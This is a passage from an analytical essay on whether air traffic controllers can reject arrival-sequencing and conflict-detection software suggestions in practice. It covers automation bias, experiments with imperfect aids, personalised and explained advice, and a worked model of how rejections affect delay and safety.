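4. So the software cannot make traffic less safe.

Normally, a sequencing tool only suggests an order and the controller may refuse it. But if the tool proposes an order that would bring a medium aircraft too close behind a heavy one, the right to refuse helps only if the controller sees the problem and acts in time. The conclusion therefore depends on step 3, which is a prediction about human attention that an air traffic organisation cannot make true by writing it into a manual.

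The conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be. It would hold only if controllers caught every bad suggestion and neglected nothing else while doing so, but a tool can improve safety overall even if they miss some. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions an unaided controller would leave too small a gap five times, and the tool would do so ten times. If the controller rejects eight of the ten bad suggestions and handles everything else well, two bad gaps remain, which is better than five. If the controller rejects only four, six remain, and the tool has made things worse. The break-even point is half. (The numbers are invented, and controllers would correct most such gaps before they became dangerous.)

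Controllers may catch a smaller share of bad suggestions as the tool improves. A controller who handles 40 arrivals an hour for four hours sees about 160 suggestions in a shift. If one in 2,000 is bad, the controller sees a bad one every 12 or 13 shifts, after checking roughly 2,000 others and finding nothing wrong.

### Permission and ability

A controller can have formal discretion, which is permission to reject a suggestion, without effective discretion, which is the ability to reject it in practice. Effective discretion depends on conditions that a procedure cannot guarantee.

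To reject a suggestion, the controller needs time to check it, choose something else and tell the pilot, as well as relevant information, such as why the software moved an aircraft back two places. There has to be an alternative plan, because the aircraft keeps flying while the controller thinks, and the controller needs enough recent practice to make that plan well. Refusing must not bring a penalty, such as a reprimand. A rule that requires a report for refusing but not for accepting can have the same effect.

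These conditions can fail separately, as three cases show.

| Condition | A turn due in 20 seconds | An order that a supervisor has accepted | A refusal that disrupts the next sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to accept, too little to replan | Usually enough | Enough, unless the other controller is busy |
| Information | Mostly on the radar screen | The supervisor's reasons may be missing | The next sector's traffic may be missing |
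| Alternative plan | Only if the controller already had one | Needs the supervisor's agreement | Needs the other controller's agreement |
| Practice | At judging turns unaided | At challenging a plan | At renegotiating a time |
| Penalty | Small | The controller has to justify the change | A colleague gets more work |

Suppose a controller has 20 seconds before an aircraft must start a turn. Checking a suggestion takes 4 seconds, working out a different plan takes 15, and giving an instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it takes 8. Accepting the suggestion therefore takes 12 seconds, which leaves 8 to spare. Rejecting it and replanning takes 27, so the turn starts 7 seconds late and the aircraft, at 220 knots, flies an extra 0.4 nautical miles. Dirkzwager and colleagues' figures imply that, in a strong wind, this could delay the landing by up to about 20 seconds.

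The controller is free to refuse the suggestion but can act on time only by accepting it. A controller who had already planned the turn would need only 12 seconds to reject the suggestion and use that plan. Showing the suggestion 20 seconds earlier would also solve the problem, if the prediction behind it was accurate enough by then.

A suggestion can be harder for a controller to reject once a supervisor has accepted it. Suppose the sequence manager has accepted a landing order that requires Flight 71 to speed up. Ten minutes before landing, its crew tells the approach controller that turbulence prevents this. The controller has time and a good reason to object, but the order stands unless the controller persuades the manager to change it. Objecting without such a clear reason would be much harder. Controllers may face a similar difficulty with SMART routes that local management has accepted.

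A supervisor's approval can also weaken the controller's check. If each of them independently catches 80 percent of bad suggestions, only 4 percent get past both, but 20 percent get through if the controller assumes the supervisor has already checked and so doesn't check again.

Flight 27, from the earlier example, is two minutes early, and the software suggests slowing it. The en route controller refuses because a faster aircraft is close behind. The approach controller in the next sector then has to delay the flight by two minutes, which adds more than seven nautical miles to its path. Knowing this, the en route controller may accept a suggestion that makes their own sector harder to manage.

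A compromise might suit both controllers. If the en route controller offers to lose one minute, the approach controller has to add less than four miles. A tool with only "accept" and "reject" buttons doesn't provide that option, although the controllers can still arrange it by phone.

Such a call is probably easier or harder depending on who answers. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed controllers in two British operations rooms and interviewed them. Controllers used more shortcuts and unspoken understandings with experienced colleagues whose style they knew, and worked more formally and cautiously with newer ones. They also kept track of how busy their colleagues were. Refusing a suggestion might take only a few words between old colleagues but could be much harder for a newly qualified controller.

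### Automation bias and complacency

Even a controller with time, information and a plan may not check a suggestion closely enough. Psychologists call it "complacency" when people monitor an automated system too little, and "automation bias" when they follow its recommendations without enough checking. Automation bias leads to two types of error. In an error of commission, the controller follows bad advice. For example, the software has the wrong wake category for an aircraft, and the controller uses the suggested gap although the correct type is in the flight data. In an error of omission, the controller fails to act because the software gave no prompt. For example, a closed exit keeps aircraft on the runway longer, the software does not account for this, and the controller does not widen the gaps.

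Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An approach controller at a busy hour works in much the same conditions. Experts become complacent too, and practice alone does not overcome it. The review also concluded that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

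Procter and Rouncefield report that British controllers are trained never to rely solely on tools when making a decision. They also learn from experience and from colleagues when a tool is likely to be wrong, and compare it with other tools if in doubt. According to *Trustworthy AI* (2025), which also examines British air traffic control, the tools are not dependable in all circumstances, but the work is safe because controllers recognise the tools' weaknesses and know how to work around them. AI tools would therefore not have to be perfect to be useful.

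This is good evidence that controllers don't simply obey their tools. It is weaker evidence of how many errors they miss, because an observer in the room will probably miss the same slightly bad suggestion if nothing goes wrong. A learned tool's faults may also be harder to remember. Controllers can remember that a rule-based predictor is always late in a strong tailwind, but retraining a learned one could remove that fault and introduce another.

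### Experiments with imperfect aids

Experiments can measure missed errors directly, because the researchers know when the software is wrong. Most of the relevant experiments involve software that detects conflicts between aircraft.

In two simulations, experienced controllers used a conflict aid in "free flight", a concept in which pilots choose their own routes. When the aid worked reliably, controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, similarly found that controllers detected conflicts earlier and more accurately with reliable automation than by hand, but that their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. It tended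 to fall further when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, although the difference was marginal.

According to General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. Those with more automation were worse at detecting collisions after the automation failed. This suggests that a tool that proposes an exact turn could leave a controller less prepared for its failure than one that proposes only the order of aircraft. But her participants learned the job for the experiment, and professionals would have far more experience.

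*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a test of whether people would have missed the same events without software. Participants faced identical events with and without an automated aid. Having the aid caused participants to miss events, and general inattention did not explain these omissions. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly, so whether it helps overall depends on how often it goes wrong and how serious its errors are.

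Not every experiment found such a loss. The FAA's *A comparison of detection efficiency on an air traffic control monitoring task* (1989) compared how well people noticed problems when they had a computer aid that occasionally failed and when they had no aid. The results did not support the researchers' expectation that the aid would make people less alert, possibly because the task was mainly monitoring. If complacency arises when other work competes for attention, people with little else to do should show less of it.

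An imperfect tool can also be useful. In the FAA's *2016 evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements*, technical problems made the conflict warning tool less reliable than planned. It still improved controllers' performance when it appeared on the radar controller's side of the workstation, the only place they used it.

Together, these results make step 3 doubtful as a general claim. Controllers catch many errors, but an aid can make them miss some they would have caught without it. How far this applies to sequencing is uncertain. When a conflict aid misses a conflict, nothing on the screen prompts a check, whereas a wrong landing order is visible. But the wrong order may look reasonable, and a controller who sees it first may stop looking for a better one. HFES (2025), the professional society for human factors research, describes this as anchoring, in which people start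 from an AI system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it.

### Rejecting good advice

Controllers can also reject advice that they should have accepted. Rovira and Parasuraman's participants felt more confident about working without the automation after using an imperfect version. That is reasonable up to a point, but a controller who sees one bad suggestion in 20 and then ignores the tool gives up 19 good ones. False alarms can cause a similar reaction. In the FAA's 2016 evaluation, controllers found it distracting and a nuisance that the older version of the warning tool gave too many yellow alerts.

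The acceptance rate alone cannot reveal either problem. Suppose two controllers each receive 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are bad, and each rejects 50, so both have an acceptance rate of 95 percent. One rejects exactly the bad suggestions, while the other rejects 50 at random, typically two or three bad ones and 47 or 48 good ones.

A better measure compares h, the share of bad suggestions that a controller rejects, with f, the share of good suggestions that the controller rejects. The careful controller has h = 1 and f = 0, while the one who rejects suggestions at random has h = f = 0.05. A controller exercises good judgment when h is much higher than f. Making a tool more persuasive is likely to reduce f, which is useful, but it may also reduce h.

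### Advice that matches the controller

Researchers have tried to reduce unnecessary rejections by making advice resemble what the controller would have done unaided, which they call conformance. The MUFASA project gave 16 controllers disguised replays of their own earlier solutions to conflicts. The controllers accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

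Its successor, MAHALO, tried to produce such advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32, because two had faulty data. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, with six situations presented six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict.

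The agent gave each controller personal advice based on their own earlier solutions, group advice based on everyone's, or "optimal" advice, which was not based on preferences and was designed to keep the aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The amount of explanation also varied. Controllers saw a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a text that included the software's target distance between the aircraft. Each controller dealt with two conflicts under all nine combinations of advice and explanation.

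Controllers could accept a suggested turn, "nudge" it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish group could reject the advice outright and move the other aircraft. Although the experiment studied acceptance, the Italian group could not refuse the software's choice of aircraft.

| Site and conflict | Distance the optimal advice aimed for | Which advice controllers agreed with more | Usual response |
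|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimal over personal and group | Accepted optimal, nudged the others |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | No clear overall difference | No clear difference |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimal over group | Accepted personal, often nudged optimal |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group over optimal | Accepted personal and group, often changed optimal |

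Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. That fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones, where controllers preferred the optimal advice in one conflict. The "personal" advice was not always very personal, because the team had too little data to train a reliable model for each controller and instead built the advice from patterns in the earlier solutions. Most controllers had not solved the same conflict the same way each time.

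In Italy's conflict A, controllers rated the optimal advice as closer to their own way of working than the personal advice. In Sweden, as in Italy, controllers agreed most with the advice they found most familiar. This supports the idea behind personalisation, even though the software often failed to identify what felt personal. The evidence is weakened, however, because controllers rated agreement and similarity at the same moment, and someone who likes a solution may readily say they would have done the same.

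The distance between the aircraft seems to explain much of the disagreement. Controllers in Italy's conflict A changed the planned distance by an average of 0.54 nautical miles after optimal advice and 1.62 after personal advice. In Sweden's conflict A, the averages were 2.02 after optimal advice and 0.70 after personal advice. The Swedish version of the optimal advice came later than most controllers would have acted and left a larger gap than most of them wanted.

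### From cruising conflicts to landing order

MAHALO and MUFASA concerned conflicts between aircraft in cruise, where a controller can usually choose among several good solutions. If one controller keeps two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and another prefers 10, both solutions are safe and the difference has little effect.

At a runway, the same kind of preference reduces the number of landings. With 3.5 nautical miles between aircraft at 140 knots, 40 can land in an hour, but a controller who prefers 4 miles would land only 35. A personalised tool that learned this preference would get fewer objections from the controller but cause more delay.

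Several controllers also have to work to the same landing order, so they could not each follow one that the software had personalised to their habits. An order personalised for the evening controller might have to change when the night controller took over.

Software could more easily personalise how a controller carries out a shared order. If Flight 27 has to lose two minutes, one controller may prefer an early speed reduction and another a slightly longer route. The target time stays the same, and the controller in the next sector may not notice the difference. The software still has to check that both methods are safe and that neither wastes much fuel.

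The finding about distance probably applies here too. Controllers in the trials of SARA, the Dutch arrival tool, also thought in distances while the software used times. A suggested landing time might be easier to judge if the display also showed the resulting gap between aircraft in miles. This would help controllers compare the suggestion with their own plan without changing the suggestion to match that plan.

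### Earned trust or familiar habits

Personalised advice can be useful even if it contains nothing new. It can save the controller the work of entering a routine solution. If it copies the controller's normal practice well, it might also catch a lapse when they are tired, but it is a poor way to check whether that practice is sound.

If a controller and the software each choose a poor solution in 5 percent of cases, and their errors are independent, both choose poorly in only 0.25 percent of cases. In the other 4.75 percent of cases where the controller chooses poorly, the software offers something better, and the disagreement is a reason to look again. Software that copied the controller perfectly would agree every time, including when the controller chose poorly. Its agreement would feel like a second opinion but provide no extra evidence that the choice was good.

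This agreement alone is not a sound basis for trust. The controller would have better grounds for trusting the tool after seeing it succeed when the two disagreed. MAHALO did not test this, since it measured how controllers responded to advice, not whether they could tell good advice from bad.

Westin and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which the software is designed to optimise the result but controllers can adjust some settings, especially the separation margin. For sequencing, the unit would need to limit those settings so that one controller's preference did not reduce the landing rate for everyone. It could also show controllers how much delay each change would add.

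Some controllers want personalisation. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues quote one who imagined the AI loading a profile of each controller's style at the start of a shift. Other participants were interested in learning new strategies from the software, which they can do only if it sometimes suggests something they would not have chosen. Two warned that trainees who used it too early might copy its strategy before developing their own.

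### Explanations and judgment

A tool can explain why its solution is better instead of matching the controller's preference. Hurter and colleagues tested this in ARTIMATION, a project on conflicts between cruising aircraft. Their software used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters possible solutions and keeps mostly the best ones. The participants were eleven experts, mainly instructors and former controllers, and ten students near the end of their training.

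Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict, then had up to a minute to study the proposed solution. The simplest display showed only the solution and the instructions to give. A heat map added the areas where each aircraft could safely fly. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the latest point at which the controller could act. Participants then drew the solution they wanted to use and answered questions.

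The explanations did not make the solution easier to understand. Participants understood it better with the simplest display than with the storyboard, and all 11 experts preferred the simplest display because it was clear and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. The display made no significant difference to trust. Brain measurements showed a weak trend suggesting that experts might be drawn to the storyboard instead.

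Experts tended to compare the software's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better unless shown otherwise. Students treated the two more equally, and were also more likely to doubt their own solution when the software disagreed. That doubt could help or harm, depending on whether the student or the software was wrong. Hurter and colleagues report participants' ratings of their own performance, but not whether they drew better solutions with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show which effect the doubt had.

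More explanation did not clearly raise acceptance in MAHALO either, and responses tended to become slightly less positive. For the optimal advice, controllers whose usual separation was close to the software's target generally responded as well or better when they saw more detail, while the others generally responded worse. In Italy's conflict B, with the fullest explanation, the median change to the planned distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second.

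Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if this leads to more rejections. That is the right aim, but their results show only that controllers became better at recognising advice that differed from their preferences. An explanation improves judgment if it increases the gap between h and f, but only makes the tool more persuasive if it lowers both by the same amount. Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION gave controllers deliberately bad advice, so neither can provide a value for h.

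*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes a suitable method from outside air traffic control. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, once before receiving a recommendation and once after. The advice was attributed to a human analyst or an AI, with high or low confidence, and was sometimes wrong. Comparing the two decisions can show when bad advice changes a correct answer and when someone keeps a wrong answer despite good advice.

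A sequencing experiment could work the same way. Twenty controllers might each choose an order for the aircraft in 50 traffic situations, seeing a suggestion after each choice and then choosing again. Five of the 50 suggestions would be deliberately bad, giving 100 bad suggestions in total. That would be enough to detect a large effect of explanations if half the controllers received explanations. But choosing first may make controllers more alert than they would be at work, so the researchers would also need a version in which the suggestion appears from the start.

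For now, the case for explanations is strongest when controllers have time to use them. Hurter and colleagues advise against giving explanations when a controller has to decide very quickly, and suggest using them in training, planning and reviews of past events. An arrival planner who has 40 minutes before a landing could look up why the software moved an aircraft back two places. An approach controller with 20 seconds until a turn would benefit more from having learned the software's weaknesses beforehand.

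## What accepting and rejecting do to safety and delay

A controller can accept or reject a suggestion, and the suggestion can be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. A good suggestion here means one that would cause less delay than the controller's own plan, and a bad one would cause more. Suppose a controller receives 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them bad, and rejects 18 of the bad ones and 98 of the good ones:

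| | Controller accepts | Controller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestion | 882, each of which saves some delay | 98, with no saving |
| Bad suggestion | 2, each of which adds delay | 18, with no harm |

A rejection counts as zero change in delay because the controller goes back to the plan they would have used anyway. This controller was wrong in 98 of 116 rejections, but the rejections may still reduce delay overall, because one bad suggestion can add far more delay than a good one saves.

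### When rejecting reduces delay

The result depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of suggestions that are bad
- d is the share of bad suggestions that the controller rejects (the same quantity as h in the previous section)
- f is the share of good suggestions that the controller rejects
- g is the delay that a good suggestion saves
- c is the delay that a bad suggestion adds

The average delay saved per suggestion is then

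(1 − p)(1 − f)g − p(1 − d)c

Suppose, using invented values, that 2 percent of suggestions are bad, a good suggestion saves 60 seconds of delay, and a bad one adds 600 seconds. A controller who accepts everything saves an average of 46.8 seconds per suggestion. The controller in the table, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, saves 51.7 seconds. At 40 arrivals an hour, that controller saves a little over three minutes more per hour.

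A very suspicious controller might catch every bad suggestion but also reject half of the good ones. That controller saves only 29.4 seconds per suggestion, because avoiding 12 seconds of harm meant giving up 29.4 seconds of savings from good suggestions.

Subtracting the result for accepting everything, (1 − p)g − pc, from the general formula gives the condition under which discretion reduces delay:

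p·d·c > (1 − p)·f·g

With the values above, d has to be at least 4.9 times f. If the tool improves until only 0.2 percent of its suggestions are bad, d has to be about 50 times f. A controller who rejects more than 2 percent of the good suggestions would then increase delay even if they caught every bad one. Accepting everything is worse than having no tool if more than one suggestion in 11 is bad.

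The formula leaves out the time controllers spend checking suggestions and any delay that rejecting them causes. The controller in the table rejects 11.6 percent of suggestions and gains 4.9 seconds per suggestion by doing so. An average extra delay of 42 seconds per rejection would cancel that gain.

### Why separation is a limit and not a cost

If the formula treats a loss of separation as a very long delay, it can favour suggestions that are too dangerous to accept. Suppose one loss of separation counts as ten hours of delay, or 36,000 seconds. If a suggestion saves 60 seconds but has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of separation, that risk counts as 36 seconds of delay, so the formula favours accepting it. A controller who accepted 160 such suggestions in every shift would have a loss of separation about every six shifts.

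A higher penalty would not solve the problem, because enough small time savings can outweigh any fixed penalty. Separation therefore has to be a strict limit, as in the scheduling problem, where a plan that breaks the minimum is invalid however much time it saves. US rules take the same approach. The FAA's *Chapter 11. Traffic Management Procedures* tells controllers to carry out metering but states that it does not have priority over separating aircraft or over the sector's own procedures.

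Every flight carries some risk, so a safety limit can't require zero risk. An air traffic organisation can set a maximum rate for losses of separation, and compare delay only between ways of working that stay below it. This can justify checking suggestions even when checking increases delay. With the improved tool, a controller who catches every bad suggestion but rejects 5 percent of the good ones adds 1.8 seconds of delay per suggestion, or 72 seconds an hour. That small delay is worth accepting if some of the bad suggestions would have brought aircraft too close together.

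Even a correct suggestion can make traffic less safe if following it takes too much attention. *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools* (2015), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found at least 54 safety reports from 2012 and 2013 about metering software. In two instances, controllers said that switching from distance-based to time-based methods in heavy traffic had made their work more complex, leading to distraction and a reported loss of separation. The reports were voluntary, so they can't show how often this happens or whether losses of separation are more common with metering than without it.

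### How one rejection spreads

In the four-aircraft example, swapping the last two aircraft reduces total delay from 360 seconds to 270. A controller who rejects the swap early gives up those 90 seconds. A late rejection can cost more, because the controller may already have slowed H2 to let M2 land first. Suppose H2 can recover only 20 of the 60 seconds it was due to lose:

| Aircraft | Swap accepted | Swap rejected early | Swap rejected late |
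|---|---|---|---|
| H1 lands at | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| M1 lands at | 150 s | 150 s | 150 s |
| H2 lands at | 270 s | 210 s | 250 s |
| M2 lands at | 210 s | 360 s | 400 s |
| Total delay | 270 s | 360 s | 440 s |

The late rejection adds 170 seconds of delay, compared with 90 for an early one. H2 lands 40 seconds later than it would after an early rejection, and so does M2, which has to stay 150 seconds behind H2.

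If the runway is busy, a late rejection also delays the aircraft behind these four. Suppose ten more medium aircraft are waiting directly behind them. The early rejection has no effect on these ten, because the next medium can land at 420 seconds with or without the swap. After the late rejection, each of the ten lands 40 seconds later, which brings the total added delay to 570 seconds. The total keeps rising with each further aircraft until there is a spare gap in the sequence.

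Software can also change the landing times of aircraft that the rejection did not directly involve. When a traffic manager changes something in the FAA's metering program, the program may recalculate landing times that were already frozen. Staff commonly call this "rippling", according to the FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)*. The recalculation can close a gap that would otherwise have gone unused, but en route controllers may already have spent ten minutes slowing aircraft to meet the old times. Tielrooij points out that frequent revisions also add to the workload of the sequence manager, who has to plan the arrival times again.

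Late changes also come during the part of the flight where times are already least predictable. In Zhang and colleagues' data for Singapore Changi, travel times within 50 nautical miles of the airport had a spread of 204 seconds, compared with 81 seconds over the preceding stretch, even though that stretch is about three times as long. Much of the variation near the airport comes from controllers holding and turning aircraft to fit them in. If controllers have already used most of the room available for this, they have little left to rearrange the aircraft into a new order.

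A controller should not accept a bad order just because rejecting it late would be disruptive. That disruption matters when the two plans are equally safe and the controller merely prefers one of them.

### When the controller knows about a storm

Rejections are most useful when the controller has information that the software lacks. In an invented example, Flight 45 is due to land at 18:20:00 on a runway that takes one aircraft every 90 seconds. At 17:55 the pilot asks to fly around a storm, which will add four and a half minutes. The software has no data on the storm, so it still predicts the normal route and suggests the same landing time.

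If the controllers keep that order, no flight lands at 18:20:00. Flight 45 reaches the runway at 18:24:30, when Flight 48 is landing, so Flight 45 has to take the next place at 18:26:00. Every flight behind it then lands 90 seconds late until there is a spare gap.

If the controller rejects the suggestion at 17:55, the three flights behind Flight 45 can each move up one place, provided they were already losing at least 90 seconds. Flight 45 then lands at 18:24:30, and the flights after it keep their times. With five flights between Flight 45 and the next spare gap, rejecting the suggestion saves nine aircraft 90 seconds each, or 13.5 minutes in total.

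*Traffic Management Advisor (TMA)*, a paper on adding weather data to the American arrival software of that name, describes aircraft that avoid storms and fall behind their metering times. Some landing slots then go unused, and several aircraft may arrive for the same slot and have to hold. Facilities often stopped metering in such weather because the suggested delays could be unmanageable or badly wrong.

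Rejecting one suggestion corrects the order for one group of aircraft, but giving the software the storm data would improve every suggestion that evening. A controller therefore does more good by telling the sequence manager about the storm than by quietly ignoring the suggested time. Controllers can also be wrong, though. If the storm clears and Flight 45 takes its normal route, the rejection will have made the sequence worse.

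### How closely controllers follow metering times

US controllers have limited freedom to reject a metering time. When metering is in use, the FAA order requires them to display the schedule and deliver aircraft within a minute of their assigned times, although some sectors may have an exception. If they cannot comply, they must coordinate with their supervisor, the traffic managers and neighbouring sectors as appropriate. Controllers can still choose how to delay an aircraft, but the order allows them to miss its assigned time only when they cannot meet it, not because they prefer another sequence.

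The 2015 audit found that practice was much looser. The auditors visited seven en route centers and seven approach facilities, and described the use of metering as "fragmented and inconsistent". Controllers complained that the countdown timer, which shows how much delay an aircraft still has to lose, could jump around, and many were reluctant to rely on it. In bad weather, facilities turned the tool off or ignored its times. At six of the seven en route centers, controllers said metering had increased their workload.

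Not all of these complaints show that controllers were right to ignore the times. The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had tested and deployed the tools for more than 15 years without a national training program for controllers. Some of the distrust may have come from poor advice, and some from controllers not knowing how to use it. The audit is also 11 years old. The FAA's current order lets traffic managers respond to an unstable timer by using a fixed distance or time between the affected aircraft until the timer settles down.

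Acceptance can differ widely between a trial and general use. The spacing tool for approach controllers that improved traffic flow by 13 percent in the 1990s never reached full national use. It had technical problems and was hard to adapt to each site, but federal auditors also concluded that getting controllers to accept and use it was a key barrier.

**Partial compliance** can lose more of the benefit than the share of missed times suggests. A gap between two aircraft is normally as planned only if both arrive on time. If controllers meet 90 percent of metering times, and misses are independent, about 81 percent of gaps are right. If they meet 70 percent, only 49 percent are. (A gap can also be right by chance when both aircraft miss their times by the same amount, so the real figures would be a little higher.)

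The auditors saw signs of this problem. At Albuquerque, the test site for a new metering feature, staff expected only limited benefits until neighbouring centers began to use it. Some controllers also had to send aircraft to one airport by time and to another by distance, which split their attention. At four of the seven approach facilities, controllers complained that aircraft were bunching up on the way to the runway, and blamed en route controllers who used metering but left too little space. The FAA said traffic managers on the two sides needed to coordinate their settings better. Meeting the target times doesn't help much if they don't suit the next controller.

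### Why nobody knows how often controllers reject suggestions

No field data exist on how often controllers reject a suggested landing order, how often they are right to do so, or how much delay results, so the values of p, d and f for a real arrival manager are unknown. The audit's interviews show that controllers sometimes ignored metering times, but not how often.

One reason is that ordinary traffic records do not contain rejections. Sharma and Robinson, in *Methodology to Define Delivery Accuracy Under Current Day ATC Operations*, examined how accurately aircraft reached their metering points on the way to Denver, Houston, Los Angeles and Phoenix in two months of 2013. They explain that such records generally do not include controllers' clearances, at least in a form that is easy to analyse. The records showed when a center had metering switched on, but there was no way to tell whether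 controllers had the list of times on their screens.

Sharma and Robinson avoided this problem by studying flights that needed almost no delay, with a scheduled time within 30 seconds of the predicted one. This is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it provides little evidence about rejections, because a controller has hardly anything to reject when the software suggests that an aircraft continue as it is. An older analysis tool had a similar limitation because it excluded flights that controllers had taken off their routes.

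Arrival times alone cannot fill this gap. An aircraft may arrive two minutes late because the controller rejected the scheduled time, the pilot slowed down too much or the wind forecast was wrong. Another may arrive on time even though the controller never looked at the list. If, without intervention, arrival times were normally distributed around the schedule with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about 68 percent of aircraft would still arrive within the one-minute margin.

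To measure the effect of rejections properly, a facility would need to record each suggestion, when it appeared and what the controller did. It would then have to estimate what would have happened if the controller had accepted the rejected suggestions, for example by replaying the traffic in a simulator. This is difficult because the rejected plans were never tried with real wind and real pilots.

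### False alerts and the "cry wolf" effect

The field evidence is better for alerts, which controllers may learn to ignore if too many are false. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. It checked whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how long that took and whether the aircraft lost separation.

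Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. But facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which suggests that they were watching the traffic themselves and used the alert as a backup.

This is reassuring, but the comparison covered only five facilities, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Radar tracks also cannot show why a controller acted. And more than half of the alerts were true, so controllers had good reason to keep paying attention.

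*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) covers the upper airspace of western Africa, where one system recorded 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months. It warns that false alerts can distract controllers and add to their workload, and that controllers might start to ignore alerts if false ones are frequent and sound the same as other alarms.

Reducing false alerts can also do harm if the system then misses real conflicts. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, a laboratory study of a cockpit traffic display, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved accuracy and left people better able to do a second task. Rovira and Parasuraman's results for controllers are consistent with this.

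These results do not apply directly to landing sequences. A metering time is harder to check than an alert, which a controller can often judge by looking at two aircraft. The danger of ignoring a true alert is also obvious, while the effects of ignoring a metering time may appear only later, in someone else's sector. These differences could explain why Wickens and colleagues found no sign that controllers had stopped responding to alerts, while the auditors met many controllers who did not want to rely on the countdown timer. The evidence about the timer is weaker, though, because it comes from interviews instead of recorded behaviour.

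### Should controllers have to give a reason?

An air traffic organisation could require controllers to give a reason for every rejection, which would help engineers find faults. If 30 controllers in a week reject suggestions because of storms, the software probably needs better weather data.

Explaining rejections would take little time on average. A controller who receives 40 suggestions an hour and rejects 11.6 percent of them would have to explain between four and five, which would take about 46 seconds at ten seconds each. But the controller would have to give each explanation while replacing the software's plan with another one, so it would be better to ask for it afterwards.

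The policy makes rejecting a suggestion more work than accepting it, so its larger effect is on which suggestions controllers reject. With g = 60 and c = 600, delay will increase unless the policy leads controllers to accept at least ten more good suggestions for every extra bad one they accept.

Suppose the policy halves the rejections of both good and bad suggestions in the example of 1,000 suggestions. The controller accepts 49 more good suggestions, which saves 2,940 seconds, but also nine more bad ones, which loses 5,400 seconds. The average saving falls from 51.7 seconds to 49.3. If the controller instead accepts 49 more good suggestions and only one more bad one, the average rises to 54.1. The policy would work well if it mainly discouraged careless rejections, and badly if it discouraged correct ones that are hard to explain. Nobody has measured which effect is more common.

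A fairer version would ask controllers to explain a random tenth of all their decisions, including acceptances. At 40 suggestions an hour, they would give about four explanations, slightly fewer than before, and accepting and rejecting would take equal effort. Engineers would receive fewer reasons for rejections, so they would find faults more slowly. Controllers could still report serious problems voluntarily, as they did with metering.

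Whichever version an organisation chooses, a controller who changes a plan still has to tell the colleagues it affects, so they can adjust their own traffic. This should not depend on whether the controller can justify the change on a form.

### Acceptance rate as a measure of success

Acceptance rate is easy to count, which makes it a tempting measure of whether a tool works. The delay model shows how misleading it can be:

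| Controller | Acceptance rate | Average delay saved per suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 46.8 s |
| Rejects 90% of bad and 10% of good suggestions | 88.4% | 51.7 s |
| Rejects 11.6% of suggestions at random | 88.4% | 41.4 s |
| Rejects all bad and half of good suggestions | 49% | 29.4 s |

In the table, the controller who saves the most delay does not have the highest acceptance rate, and two controllers with the same rate differ by ten seconds in the delay saved per suggestion. A manager who rewarded acceptance would encourage the best of these controllers to stop checking the suggestions.

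Rewarding a high acceptance rate would also give developers an incentive to make the software overly cautious. A program that always suggested the order the aircraft were already flying in would get very few objections and save almost no time. Developers could raise the rate further by withholding any suggestion that controllers might dispute, including some of the most useful ones.

The acceptance rate also depends on when the tool is running. Suppose controllers accept 95 percent of 900 suggestions in good weather and ignore all 100 suggestions in storms. The overall rate is 85.5 percent. If the facility turns the tool off in storms, the rate rises to 95 percent, although the tool is no more useful. Some facilities did turn it off in storms, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General.

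Acceptance rate can still be a useful warning sign. The software may have a faulty wind feed if the rate falls from 90 percent to 60 overnight, and a rate of 100 percent every busy evening may mean controllers don't have time to check the suggestions. Somebody has to review the suggestions to find out what happened.

The FAA's published results for SMART have the opposite gap, because they give an average saving but no count of rejections. Estimates of savings can also leave out costs. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, estimated that new arrival routes at Houston would save airlines $6.1 million a year in fuel, mainly through smoother descents that metering made easier. It also found that metering might be adding delays, but left the cost of those delays out of the estimate. A facility could not have learned about the fuel savings or the possible delays just from how often its controllers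 accepted the suggested times.

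## Approval, records and responsibility

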